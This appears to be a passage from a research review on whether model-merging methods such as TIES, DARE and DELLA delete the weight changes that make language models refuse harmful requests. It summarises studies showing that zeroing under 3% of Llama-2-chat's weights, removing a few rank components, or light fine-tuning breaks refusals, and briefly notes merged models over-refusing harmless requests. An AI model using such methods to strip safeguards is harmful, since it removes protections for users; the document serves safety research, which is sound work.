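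These merging experiments used models trained for reasoning, programming or agent tasks and measured those skills, so applying the results to safety is an inference. If reinforcement learning for refusal also produces fragile updates, merging could remove refusals even without trimming. A comparison with Task Arithmetic, which doesn't trim, is therefore essential.

### Which weights does refusal depend on?

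The claim that safety depends on few weights comes largely from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for weights in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat that matter for refusing harmful requests and for little else. They collected refusals to harmful instructions and, separately, answers to ordinary ones. For each set they gave every weight W a score:

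I(W) = average of |W · ∂L/∂W|

L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the given answer a high probability. A weight's score estimates how much setting it to zero would change the loss. Within each row of a matrix, Wei and colleagues selected the weights with the highest scores for refusals, excluding those that also scored highly for ordinary answers.

Setting the remaining weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate on the 7B model from zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Deleting the top safety weights without sparing those needed for ordinary answers lowered accuracy to about 0.35. An attack counted as successful if the reply lacked typical refusal phrases, so some successful attacks may not have produced anything useful to an attacker.

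They found something similar for rank. Each matrix in the 7B model has up to 4,096 independent components, and removing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%) broke most refusals. In one case, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose to 71% while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

Wei and colleagues' 3% figure does not show how many weights the safety update consists of, because they scored whole weights and set them to zero. Trimming instead returns weights to their reference values. Zeroing whole weights can do far more damage than removing weight changes. Yu and colleagues found that dropping 10% of the whole weights of WizardLM-13B cut its instruction-following score from 67.20 to 8.56, although many models keep their skills after losing 90% of their weight changes. A weight can also be vital for refusal even if safety training barely moved it, because pre-training had already given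 it a useful value.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights preserves safety during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 7B chat model on 100 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, which raised the attack success rate to 94%. Freezing the 67% of weights that mattered most for safety only reduced this to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the old safety mechanism. By the same logic, a merged model could keep every safety change and still refuse fewer harmful requests because of what the other models add.

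Later work broadly supports the idea that a small part of a model can control refusal. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after DPO and ranked their neurons, units inside feed-forward blocks with thousands of weights each, by how much their activity had changed. Copying the activity of the top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, into the pre-DPO model gave it more than 90% of the safety that DPO had added. Copying the activity of random neurons had a significantly weaker effect. This comes closer to measuring the safety update, although many small weight changes in earlier layers could cause a large change in one neuron's activity.

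Other researchers have turned the idea into training methods. *NLSR* (2024) uses the same weight-times-gradient score to choose which parts of a damaged model to repair. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained only groups of safety-relevant neurons and came close to the robustness of full fine-tuning across 14 models. *SafeEvo* (2026) finds a refusal circuit in the model before alignment and confines safety training to it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that, on a 1B model, safety edits of rank 8 or 16 worked about as well as edits of much higher rank.

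The successes show that a developer can fit safety training into a sparse or low-rank update. Ordinary safety training has no such restriction and may spread its changes more widely. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, DPO's update had a higher rank than supervised fine-tuning's, though the task was reasoning rather than safety.

### Does the size of a change predict its importance?

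Adapting the score from Wei and colleagues shows what trimming leaves out. Trimming an entry τ moves the weight by −τ, so the loss on refusals changes by roughly

|τ · ∂L/∂W|

TIES ranks weight changes only by their size, |τ|. Suppose one weight changed by 0.001 and the loss has a slope of 1 there, while another changed by 0.0002 and the slope is 20. Undoing the first change shifts the loss by about 0.001, and undoing the second shifts it by about 0.004. TIES would delete the second change before the first, although the second affects the loss about four times as much. Multiplying each change by its slope treats each weight separately, so this estimate misses cases where many changes matter only together.

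Larger weight changes may matter more, because plain gradient descent moves a weight further when the loss is steeper, so large changes tend to be ones that helped during training. But most developers train language models with optimizers in the Adam family, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This makes the steps more even and weakens the link between size and importance. Rounding to bfloat16 probably weakens it further.

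The TIES and DARE papers disagree about how much small changes matter for skills, and Wu and colleagues add a result from models trained with reinforcement learning. When changes conflict, their merging method keeps the one to which the model's output is more sensitive, whatever its size. Leaving out this step lowered the MATH score of a 7B merge from 70.78 to 63.52, while leaving out either of the other two steps lowered it by about three points or less. This suggests that size is a poor way to settle conflicts between such models, at least in mathematics.

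The neuron experiment is the best evidence that large changes matter most for safety, but it ranked changes in activity rather than changes in weights. Wei and colleagues ranked weights by their importance for refusal, and the studies of update size measured how far training moved weights. None of these studies ranked the same weight changes by both, so there is still no direct evidence that safety depends on the changes that TIES deletes.

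## What does sign election do to the smaller update?

Trimming treats a short safety vector just like a long one, but in the sign election a long vector can overrule a short one.

As McClendon points out, when TIES merges two models, it keeps the larger entry in every sign conflict and discards the smaller one.

### Four weights and two models

An invented example shows what can happen when at least one of the two entries survives trimming. A skill model and a safety model have four weights each, and TIES trims at a density of 75%, so each task vector loses its smallest entry. The numbers are weight changes in thousandths.

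| Weight | Skill model | Safety model | Task Arithmetic (λ = 0.5) | TIES (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the signs conflict | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 2: the signs agree | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3: TIES has trimmed the skill entry | +0.05 | −0.2 | −0.075 | −0.2 |
| 4: TIES has trimmed the safety entry | −0.7 | +0.03 | −0.335 | −0.7 |

Weight 1 is the bad case for safety because TIES discards the safety change and applies the opposing skill change at full size. This leaves the weight further from its safety-trained value than Task Arithmetic would. On weight 2, both methods move the weight in the same direction as safety training did, but twice as far.

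On weight 3, the safety change keeps its full −0.2 because TIES leaves zeros out of its average. The skill model benefits from the same rule on weight 4.

How often each case occurs depends on the density. Suppose the two vectors' surviving entries fall on weights independently of each other and their signs agree half the time. At a density of 20%, 80% of the surviving safety entries then have no surviving skill entry at the same weight, 10% agree with one and 10% conflict with one. Without trimming, half of all safety entries would face a conflict. Trimming therefore prevents most conflicts, but it first deletes 80% of the safety vector's entries.

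Real task vectors come fairly close to this estimate. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a 7B mathematics model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Of the largest 10% of the reinforcement-learning changes, 48.33% had an opposing change in the full supervised fine-tuning vector, and 7.1% had one when that vector was also trimmed to its largest 10%. If positions and signs were independent, the shares would be 50% and 5%.

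### How often does the larger update win?

A short calculation gives the share of conflicts that the larger update should win. It is an original calculation, not a published result, and it assumes that the entries of both vectors are independent and normally distributed around zero. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the larger update's entries and σ₂ that of the smaller update's. The two entries for one weight are then σ₁U and σ₂V, where U and V are standard normal variables. The larger update wins if

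|V| / |U| < σ₁ / σ₂

Plotted as a point on a plane, (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The angle arctan(|V|/|U|) is therefore spread evenly between 0 and π/2, and the chance that it falls below arctan(σ₁/σ₂) is

P(larger update wins) = (2/π) · arctan(σ₁/σ₂)

The signs are independent of the sizes, so the formula holds for the weights where the signs conflict.

| σ₁/σ₂ | Conflicts won by the larger update |
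|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 30 | 98% |

The formula should also fit DARE-TIES if both vectors have the same drop rate and the merge does no further trimming. Random dropping leaves a representative sample of each vector, and rescaling enlarges both samples by the same factor.

Trimming by size makes sign election favor the larger update even more. At a density of 20%, TIES keeps only entries that lie more than 1.28 standard deviations from zero. If the skill vector's entries are four times as large as the safety vector's, its smallest surviving entry is about 5.1 times the safety vector's standard deviation, and almost no safety entry is that large. Conflicts are rarer at this density than in an untrimmed merge, but the skill vector would set the sign in practically all of them.

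Two unrelated vectors have opposite signs on about half of their weights by chance, so a sign conflict doesn't mean that the two kinds of training had opposing aims. In McClendon's merge of two agents, the signs agreed on 51.9% of the weights that both had changed, and he describes the choice between the conflicting entries as arbitrary.

### A merge in which refusal was the larger update

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested the effect of merging two safety skills of unequal size. They made two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. One learned from about 262,000 examples in the WildJailbreak dataset to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The other learned from about 9,000 examples in the CARES benchmark to grade how harmful a medical prompt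 is, from 0 to 3. Both runs used full fine-tuning with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data.

The refusal vector was 4 to 5 times as long as the harm-grading vector in every layer. The two were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Where their signs conflicted, sign election chose the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues merged the two models in equal proportions using four methods: TIES, DARE-TIES, linear averaging, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The two models' full weights were so nearly parallel that SLERP was effectively linear averaging.

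| Model | Harm grades correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges lost harm grading, the safety skill with the smaller update, though averaging kept a little of it. TIES and DARE-TIES kept none, as one would expect if sign election favours the larger update.

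Under the hypothesis about TIES, refusal should disappear, but here it had the larger update and survived. The update was most likely larger because the refusal model saw about 29 times as many training examples. Sign election favours safety training when it produces the larger update. The TIES merge also inherited the refusal model's overcaution, answering only 74.3% of harmless requests.

Sign election can explain only a small part of the loss. Linear averaging uses neither trimming nor sign election, yet it cut harm grading from 77.0% to 12.7%. TIES lost a further 12 points, but it is unknown how much of that came from trimming and how much from sign election.

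The test may also exaggerate the loss. Guessing at random among four grades would score 25%, so a model that scores 12.7% or less is probably often giving no grade. The two models had learned incompatible replies to a harmful prompt, one giving a grade and the other refusing. Fine-tuning for harm grading had already cut Gemma's refusals from 28.7% to 0.8%. Merging such models might lose one behaviour even if their updates were the same size.

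The refusal vector's 73.5% share of conflicts is lower than the formula predicts. A ratio between 4 and 5 should give 84 to 87%, while 73.5% corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3. This may be because a minority of very large changes accounts for much of the refusal vector's length, so its typical change is less than four times the size of a typical harm-grading change. The normal distribution would then be a poor fit.

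### The rerun with matched data

Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated every merge to separate the effects of size and amount of data. The share of the model's weight changes above 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%.

| Model | Harm grades correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
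| Refusal model, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear merge | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP merge | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES merge | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Harm grading did not recover in the linear, SLERP or TIES merges. DARE-TIES reversed its earlier result and kept more harm grading than any other merge, but it refused attacks about as rarely as the original Gemma, probably because random dropping had removed too much of the smaller refusal update.

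Choudhary and colleagues interpret the rerun as causal evidence that size decides which skill survives. The evidence is rather weak. If a large gap in size had been the main cause, narrowing it should have restored some harm-grading accuracy in the linear merge, but accuracy fell by two points. They also acknowledge that the new refusal model was weaker at refusing before merging, at 77.0% against 88.0%, so its size and its strength changed together. A direct test, which they left to future work, would rescale the two original vectors to the same length before merging.

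They also examined which attention heads each model needed. An attention head is a unit within a layer that passes information between words, and Gemma-3-1B has 104 of them. With the original models, the TIES merge still relied on 13 of the 17 heads that only the refusal model had needed, but on just 13 of the 30 that only the harm-grading model had needed. The linear average relied on 14 of the 17 and 13 of the 30, so TIES was no more selective by this measure.

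In the rerun, each model had 26 heads that the other did not need. TIES was the only method that still kept more heads from the refusal model than from the harm-grading model, 15 against 11. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that sign election amplifies small differences in size. A gap of four heads is weak evidence, especially since they searched for the necessary heads only once per model and other sets might have worked equally well.

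### Does unequal size hurt TIES more than Task Arithmetic?

The best evidence that it does comes from image models. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) merged eight versions of the image model CLIP, each fine-tuned to classify a different kind of picture. They then retrained one of the eight at ten times the learning rate, which made its task vector 5 to 7 times as long, and merged again. They repeated this for each of the eight and averaged the results.

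| Merge of eight image models | Similar lengths | One long vector | Long vector shrunk and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic, smaller CLIP | 70.4% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| TIES, smaller CLIP | 74.0% | 59.1% | 73.1% |
| Task Arithmetic, larger CLIP | 84.0% | 78.6% | 83.9% |
| TIES, larger CLIP | 85.0% | 74.0% | 84.4% |

One long vector lowered TIES's score by about twice as many points as Task Arithmetic's, and TIES went from being the better method to the worse one. This fits the idea that sign election adds to the damage, although the experiment did not separate it from the other steps in TIES. In the repair, Yoshida and colleagues not only shrank the long vector to the average length of the others but also briefly trained the shrunken model to imitate its original answers.

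They also explain why plain addition suffers when lengths differ. If two orthogonal vectors have lengths in the ratio δ, shorter to longer, the cosine similarity between their sum and the shorter one is

δ / √(1 + δ²)

When the refusal vector is four times as long as the harm-grading vector, their sum has a similarity of 0.24 to harm grading and 0.97 to refusal. This may be why the linear merge of the two Gemma models kept so little harm grading. Despite the low similarity, averaging keeps half of every change in the smaller update, and the skill fails only if the larger changes disrupt the computation that those smaller changes support.

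Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking long vectors rather than stretching short ones. Shrinking did little harm to their models, but tripling a task vector lowered accuracy on every task below that of the pre-trained model. *Task Alignment* (2026), which also studies vision models, uses a similar baseline that shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging. Following this advice might weaken refusal if the safety vector is the longer one, and would weaken the skill if the safety vector is the shorter one.

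The gap was much larger in the comparison by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, where the supervised vector was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement-learning vector. The formula implies that the supervised vector would set the sign in 98% of conflicts even without trimming. The TIES merge averaged 37.8 on six mathematics benchmarks, below both its parents (44.1 and 45.5). The researchers suggest that sign election let the supervised vector dominate.

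Their own control experiment suggests, however, that the failure probably came mostly from the way TIES trimmed the vectors. They changed only the trimming step, keeping the largest 30% of entries and then scaling them up to restore the vector's original length. The merge scored 48.4, above both parents, even though one vector was still 30 times as long as the other and TIES still elected signs. A heavily outvoted update can apparently still contribute, perhaps through the weights where the other update doesn't oppose it.

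### Voting by count

Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes two ways to elect a sign in PEFT, the adapter library. The default, "total", adds up the entries, as Yadav and colleagues do. The alternative, "frequency", ignores the size of the entries and counts how many are positive and how many are negative.

Choosing the sign by counting models, instead of adding up their changes, helps safety when several of the merged models share the same safety change. Suppose two chat models each changed a weight by −0.2 and a mathematics model changed it by +0.9. The total is +0.5, so adding gives the mathematics model's positive sign, but counting gives the chat models' negative sign, two to one. Counting hurts a lone safety model that made a large change. If it changed a weight by −0.9 and three skill models each changed it by +0.2, the total is −0.3, so adding keeps the safety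 model's negative sign, but counting gives the positive sign, three to one.

With only two models, every conflict is a tie. A copy of PEFT's code published on Hugging Face breaks ties by choosing the positive sign. The smaller update's sign would then be chosen in about half of the conflicts, whatever the update's size, compared with 16% under the formula when its entries are a quarter as large. But in these conflicts, its changes would survive only if they were positive, regardless of their importance for refusal.

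Hugging Face reports that counting often worked better than adding when its developers merged adapters. Its post gives no scores to support this and no evidence about refusal. The examples are text adapters for tasks such as mental-health advice and image adapters for styles such as pixel art.

Someone who wants to protect a short safety vector might instead give it a larger merge weight, the number that multiplies each model's changes. In the PEFT code, this multiplication comes after the vote, so a safety change that loses the vote stays out of the merge at any merge weight. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a version of TIES that applies the merge weights before the vote. In that version, if a safety vector is a quarter as long as the opposing vector, quadrupling its merge weight would give the two roughly equal chances. The same paper describes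 SCE, a method that keeps changes to a model weight only if all the models agree on the sign. When two models conflict, SCE removes both the safety change and the opposing skill change.

For LoRA adapters, PEFT's ordinary TIES option elects signs for the entries of each adapter's two small matrices, not for the weight changes those matrices produce when multiplied. Reversing the signs of a column in one matrix and the matching row in the other leaves every weight change the same, but it reverses the signs those entries contribute to the election. A safety change could therefore be kept or dropped for reasons unrelated to its effect on the model. PEFT's "ties_svd" option avoids this by multiplying the matrices first and electing signs for the actual weight changes, but it uses more memory.

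## What do random dropping and rescaling do to safety?

Trimming and sign election both favour large changes over small ones. DARE gives every entry in a task vector the same chance of being kept, and rescaling the kept entries compensates on average for the dropped ones. The risk to safety comes from chance variation in which entries are dropped, and it depends on how many weights carry the safety update.

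### Right on average, wrong in a single draw

In the earlier ten-entry example, two changes of 0.9 and 0.8 made a chat model follow instructions, and eight changes of 0.2 together made it refuse harmful requests. At a drop rate of 80%, DARE would delete as many entries on average as trimming to a density of 20%, then multiply the remaining entries by 5.

| Behaviour | Original strength | After trimming | After DARE |
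|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (eight changes of 0.2) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 on average, but zero in 17% of draws |
| Instruction following (0.9 and 0.8) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 on average, but zero in 64% of draws |

Trimming always deletes refusal in this example. DARE usually keeps some of it and is more likely to delete instruction following than refusal, because instruction following depends on only two weights. DARE can also make refusal too strong. If three of the eight safety changes survive, refusal has a strength of 3.0, nearly twice the original, and the model might start refusing harmless requests.

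A short calculation gives the typical size of the error. The formulas and figures in it are original calculations, not published measurements. Let c be what one weight change contributes to an output of the layer, which is the change multiplied by its input. DARE turns c into c/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and into zero with probability p. The average is still c, and the variance is c² · p/(1 − p). Because DARE drops each entry independently, the variances add up:

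variance of the output = p/(1 − p) · (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_m²)

If m changes contribute equally, their total is mc. Dividing the standard deviation by this total gives

relative error = √( p / ((1 − p) · m) )

At a drop rate of 90%, the relative error is 10% for 900 weights and 100% for nine. With nine weights, DARE deletes all of them in 39% of draws. In another 39%, one survives and produces about the right effect after rescaling. In the remaining 23%, two or more survive and the effect is at least double what it should be.

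Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to DARE's original justification in *DARE the Extreme*. An unchanged average is weak evidence about any one draw, and a merge uses only one. They proved a limit on the error that holds with any chosen probability. For drop rates above 50%, this limit is a multiple of the standard deviation given above. For example, with 95% probability, the error in an output is at most about 2.7 standard deviations.

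### Few weights or small weights

A safety update is vulnerable to trimming when its changes are small compared with the others in its vector, and to DARE when it relies on few weights. Trimming is therefore the main risk to an update made of many small changes, and DARE is the main risk to one made of a handful of large changes.

The error from random dropping depends on the number of weights that contribute, not their percentage. Wei and colleagues broke refusal in Llama-2-chat by zeroing fewer than 3% of its weights. Even if the safety update were that sparse, it would still change about 120 weights in a row of 4,096, and 120 equal contributions give a relative error of 27% at a drop rate of 90%. Many rows contribute to a refusal, so some of these errors would average out.

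A low-rank update could withstand random dropping and rescaling even better. If a rank-one update is spread evenly over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the input matches its pattern, each output sums 4,096 equal contributions and has a relative error of about 5%. If refusal depends on the combined effect of all the outputs, it draws on 16.8 million contributions and the error falls below 0.1%.

These figures assume that all the contributions push in the same direction. When some cancel, the total shrinks but the random error doesn't. Suppose 540 of 900 equal contributions favour refusal and 360 oppose it. The net effect equals that of 180 contributions, so the relative error at a drop rate of 90% rises from 10% to 50%. Real updates probably contain a lot of cancellation, so counting changed weights will tend to make DARE look safer than it is.

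The calculation also covers only one linear layer, whereas a refusal depends on dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, where errors can grow or shrink. Because the calculation adds up the contribution of each weight change separately, it misses any dependence between changes, which Yu and colleagues suspected in WizardLM-70B.

### Dropping without rescaling

Without rescaling, randomly dropping a fraction p of the weight changes shrinks the expected effect of the whole update to 1 − p of its original size. At a drop rate of 90%, the model keeps on average a tenth of the effect of fine-tuning, and the relative error from randomly choosing which changes to drop is as large as it is with rescaling.

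Yu and colleagues found that scores were already noticeably worse when they dropped 30 or 40% of the changes without rescaling. *DELLA-Merging* (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives figures for a single fine-tuned model at five drop rates. The second column of the table is calculated from the drop rate.

| Drop rate | Expected strength without rescaling | Score without rescaling | Score with rescaling |
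|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 39.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 33.7 | 47.3 |
| 70% | 30% | 13.0 | 43.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.4 | 45.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 46.4 |

The score barely depends on the drop rate with rescaling, but without it the skill has almost disappeared when 80% of the weight changes are dropped. This suggests that, for this skill, shrinking the overall weight change does far more harm than randomly choosing which changes to drop.

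If refusal behaves the same way, leaving out rescaling would weaken refusal wherever the safety update is in the vector that DARE thins (cases B and C). In case A, where safety is in the reference model and the vector contains only a skill, leaving out rescaling should help safety because it shrinks whatever damage the skill training did to refusals, but it also weakens the skill.

A user can undo the shrinking without noticing by raising λ. Dropping 90% of a vector without rescaling and then adding it with λ = 10 gives exactly the same weights as DARE with λ = 1. Two merges with the same drop rate can therefore affect safety very differently if their values of λ differ.

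Rescaling can also shift the balance between skills. When Deep and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a coding model, rescaling raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 42.2 to 63.8 but lowered the coding score from 25.6 to 19.2. Rescaling enlarges every vector, which also enlarges the conflicts between them. Safety could therefore suffer as coding did here, even if the safety vector keeps its expected strength.

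### Where DARE breaks down

The first limit on DARE is a very high drop rate. Deng and colleagues applied DARE to four models fine-tuned for mathematics and tested them on the same grade-school problems. The last column shows the scores when they tuned the rescaling factor on held-out examples instead of setting it to 1/(1 − p).

| Model | No dropping | DARE, 95% dropped | DARE, 99% dropped | Tuned rescaling, 99% dropped |
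|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |

The smallest model already failed at a drop rate of 95%. This fits the variance formula, since fewer weights contribute to each output in a small model, so there is less averaging. The results also varied between random draws. Over four runs at a drop rate of 99%, BERT averaged 79.96 on a test of recognizing paraphrases, with a standard deviation of 6.07. A DARE merge published at such a rate comes from a single draw, so a good average over several draws wouldn't guarantee that the published model is safe.

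Tuned rescaling works by accepting a weaker update in exchange for less randomness. At a drop rate of 99%, DARE multiplies the survivors by 100. On two other language tasks, Deng and colleagues found that BERT did best with factors of about 56 and 30, which leave on average 56% and 30% of the update. The formula for equal contributions agrees with them on the direction. The factor that minimizes the expected squared error is 1/q, where

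q = (1 − p) + p/m

At a drop rate of 90%, the best rescaling factor for an update spread over 900 weights is almost the usual 10. For an update concentrated in nine weights, the best factor is 5, which preserves only half the update's strength on average.

This could weaken safety unnoticed in case B, where one vector holds both the chat model's skills and its refusals. A user who tunes the factor on a skill also shrinks the refusal part of the vector by the same proportion, and would not learn from the tuning whether a model with 30% of its safety update still refuses.

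DARE also fails when the weight changes are large, as it did with WizardCoder-Python-13B. Yu and colleagues warn that changes can reach about 0.03 after continued pre-training such as Code Llama's. Deng and colleagues saw the same failure with MetaMath-llema-7B, whose training included a large collection of mathematical text. Its weight changes averaged 0.017, and it scored 64.5 on grade-school mathematics before DARE dropped any of them.

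| Share of changes deleted | Smallest changes deleted | DARE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.0 | 51.0 |
| 30% | 61.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 32.0 | 0 |

Deleting by size was clearly better here, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found for models with small changes.

This is consistent with the formula for the relative error, even though the formula does not contain the size of the changes. Making every change ten times larger also makes the random error ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same. But the error also has to be small compared with the signals from the reference model's own weights. A 10% error that hardly matters in a tiny adjustment can overwhelm the rest of the computation and break the whole model when the adjustment is large.

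A merge that subtracts a raw pre-trained model from a heavily trained chat model could run into this problem. The merged model would probably produce garbled text, not fluent help with harmful requests. Safety tests that count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack would rate such a model very unsafe, so evaluators should also test its ordinary skills.

Random dropping can also damage LoRA adapters. Deng and colleagues trained BERT with LoRA and dropped 90% of the adapters' entries, a rate at which most fully fine-tuned models still work. The score on classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 94.27 to 48.05, about the same as guessing, although tuned rescaling brought it back to 90.25. Scores on the other three tasks fell by seven to nine points. A LoRA adapter has few entries, so the effects of random dropping average out much less.

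Deng and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning itself. They added a penalty on the sum of the squared changes, which is closely related to the sum in the variance formula. On the film reviews, this raised BERT's score from 51.00 to 88.17 when DARE dropped 99% of the changes. A developer could presumably train refusals the same way so that they survive DARE. But this penalty favours many small changes over a few large ones, and trimming would delete the small ones first if a merge later put them in the same vector as larger ones. For models whose changes would be deleted by size, Deng and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to leave fewer but larger changes.

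### Does the loss stay the same?

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explain DARE's success through the loss. They multiply each edit by the slope of the loss, as in the earlier estimate for a single trimmed change, and add up the results:

ΔL ≈ Σ (edit to each weight) × (slope of the loss at that weight)

DARE randomly sets some weight changes to zero and enlarges the others, regardless of the slope of the loss. Over billions of weights, the resulting increases and decreases in loss should nearly cancel. Trimming removes only the small changes, so its effects on the loss need not cancel. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated loss change from trimming was fairly low at modest drop rates, but at 90% trimming performed worse than DARE.

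Tang and colleagues argue that their result for DARE holds for any dataset used to measure the loss. If so, it should also hold for refusals to harmful requests. But the cancellation requires many terms of similar size. If a handful of weights account for most of the loss on refusals, one random draw can raise that loss sharply while leaving the loss on everything else unchanged. The variance formula shows the same weakness.

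Their most informative experiment replaced dropping with milder edits. They split the changes into two groups, then multiplied one group by a number k and the other by a factor chosen to keep the total constant. The score on grade-school mathematics stayed between 75 and 77 for every k from 0.5 to 1.5 when they split the changes at random, and between 74 and 77 when they separated negative changes from positive ones. It fell to between 0 and 27 when they split the changes by whether the change times the slope was positive or negative.

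A selection rule can therefore be far from random and still be harmless, if it is unrelated to the product of change and slope.

However, the formula can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the initial slopes, splitting by that product should have lowered the loss for values of k above 1, yet the score fell to 0.15 at k = 1.1. Pushing every weight in a coordinated direction evidently takes the model beyond the range where those slopes are a good guide. Tang and colleagues call randomness in the product "necessary and sufficient" for keeping performance, but this experiment can't support a claim that strong.

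They also found that models kept most of their performance when a negative k reversed the sign of some changes, provided that the remaining changes were enlarged to compensate. This seems to conflict with the TIES paper, where reversing the largest changes steadily lowered performance. The results may differ because Yadav and colleagues did not compensate for the reversals and chose the largest changes instead of random ones. If the sign of an individual change matters as little as Tang and colleagues suggest, losing a few sign conflicts may also harm a safety update less than expected, unless the losses all fall on changes that matter for refusal.

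### DELLA, between trimming and DARE

DELLA drops entries at random but drops small ones more often. Deep and colleagues rank the changes within each row of a weight matrix, from the largest (rank 0) to the smallest (rank n − 1). The drop probability then rises in equal steps:

pᵢ = p − ε/2 + (ε/n) · rᵢ

Here p is roughly the average drop rate, rᵢ is the rank of a change, and ε sets how far the drop probabilities pᵢ spread around that average. DELLA multiplies each surviving change by its own factor, 1/(1 − pᵢ), so small changes are scaled up more than large ones and the expected output is again unchanged. With ε = 0, all the probabilities are equal and DELLA becomes DARE. If the probabilities are 0 for the largest changes and 1 for the rest, it becomes the trim step of TIES.

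In the ten-entry example, with p = 80% and ε = 0.2, DELLA gives the two large instruction-following changes drop probabilities of 70% and 72%, and the eight safety changes between 74% and 88%. All eight safety changes disappear in about 18% of draws, compared with 17% under DARE. The chance of losing both instruction-following changes is 50%, down from 64% under DARE. DELLA therefore gives large changes useful protection with little harm to small ones, at least with this moderate spread. If the drop probability for small changes is exactly 1, they are always removed and rescaling cannot compensate.

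Deep and colleagues merged models for instruction following, mathematics and coding. Averaged over four combinations, DELLA scored 1.2 points above DARE and 3.6 above TIES, but none of the tests measured refusal. The researchers kept sign election in every method and searched for the best drop rate for each, so this is a reasonably fair test of how the methods delete weight changes.

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes versions of DARE-TIES and DELLA that replace trimming with random dropping but keep sign election. A small safety change can therefore survive the dropping and still be discarded by sign election. This should be rare with two models at a drop rate of 90%, because few of one model's surviving changes will coincide with a surviving change of the opposite sign in the other.

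### What tests of refusal exist?

No published study appears to have measured how refusals change when only DARE's drop rate varies. The closest is the DARE-TIES merge in which Choudhary and colleagues lost most of the refusals, but they changed the training data, not the drop rate, between their two rounds of merging.

RESTA (2024), a method for restoring refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, looks at first like a direct test, because its developers tried it with and without DARE. RESTA adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. With DARE, the calculation is

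θ_new = θ_ref + DARE(τ_skill) + λ · τ_safety

This comparison applies DARE only to the skill vector, so it can test whether a thinned skill vector interferes with a safety vector, but not whether a safety update survives random dropping.

Dropping 90% of the skill changes does not, on average, reduce the damage that fine-tuning did to refusals, because rescaling restores that damage along with the skill. Any benefit to refusals would have to come from the random error, or from the way the thinned vector interacts with the safety vector.

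*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues, proposes a method called IRR for the same repair. IRR removes the skill changes it identifies as unsafe. Because this selection is not random, it can also reduce the expected damage to refusals.

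## Do models merged with TIES or DARE come out less safe?

TIES merges complied with more harmful requests than Task Arithmetic merges when the reference model had only been pre-trained (case B). When the reference was a safety-trained chat model (case A), the two methods gave almost the same results. When one of the merged vectors came from safety training alone (case C), TIES and DARE merges were safer than Task Arithmetic merges, but not reliably safer than plain averaging. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of trimming.

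Merging can weaken refusals whichever method is used, as *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) reported. According to Ma, Shi and colleagues, the paper used fixed harmful prompts and a classifier, Llama Guard, to label the answers, and showed that merging skill models into an aligned model makes it less safe. The narrower question is whether deleting weight changes during merging reduces safety more than keeping them all.

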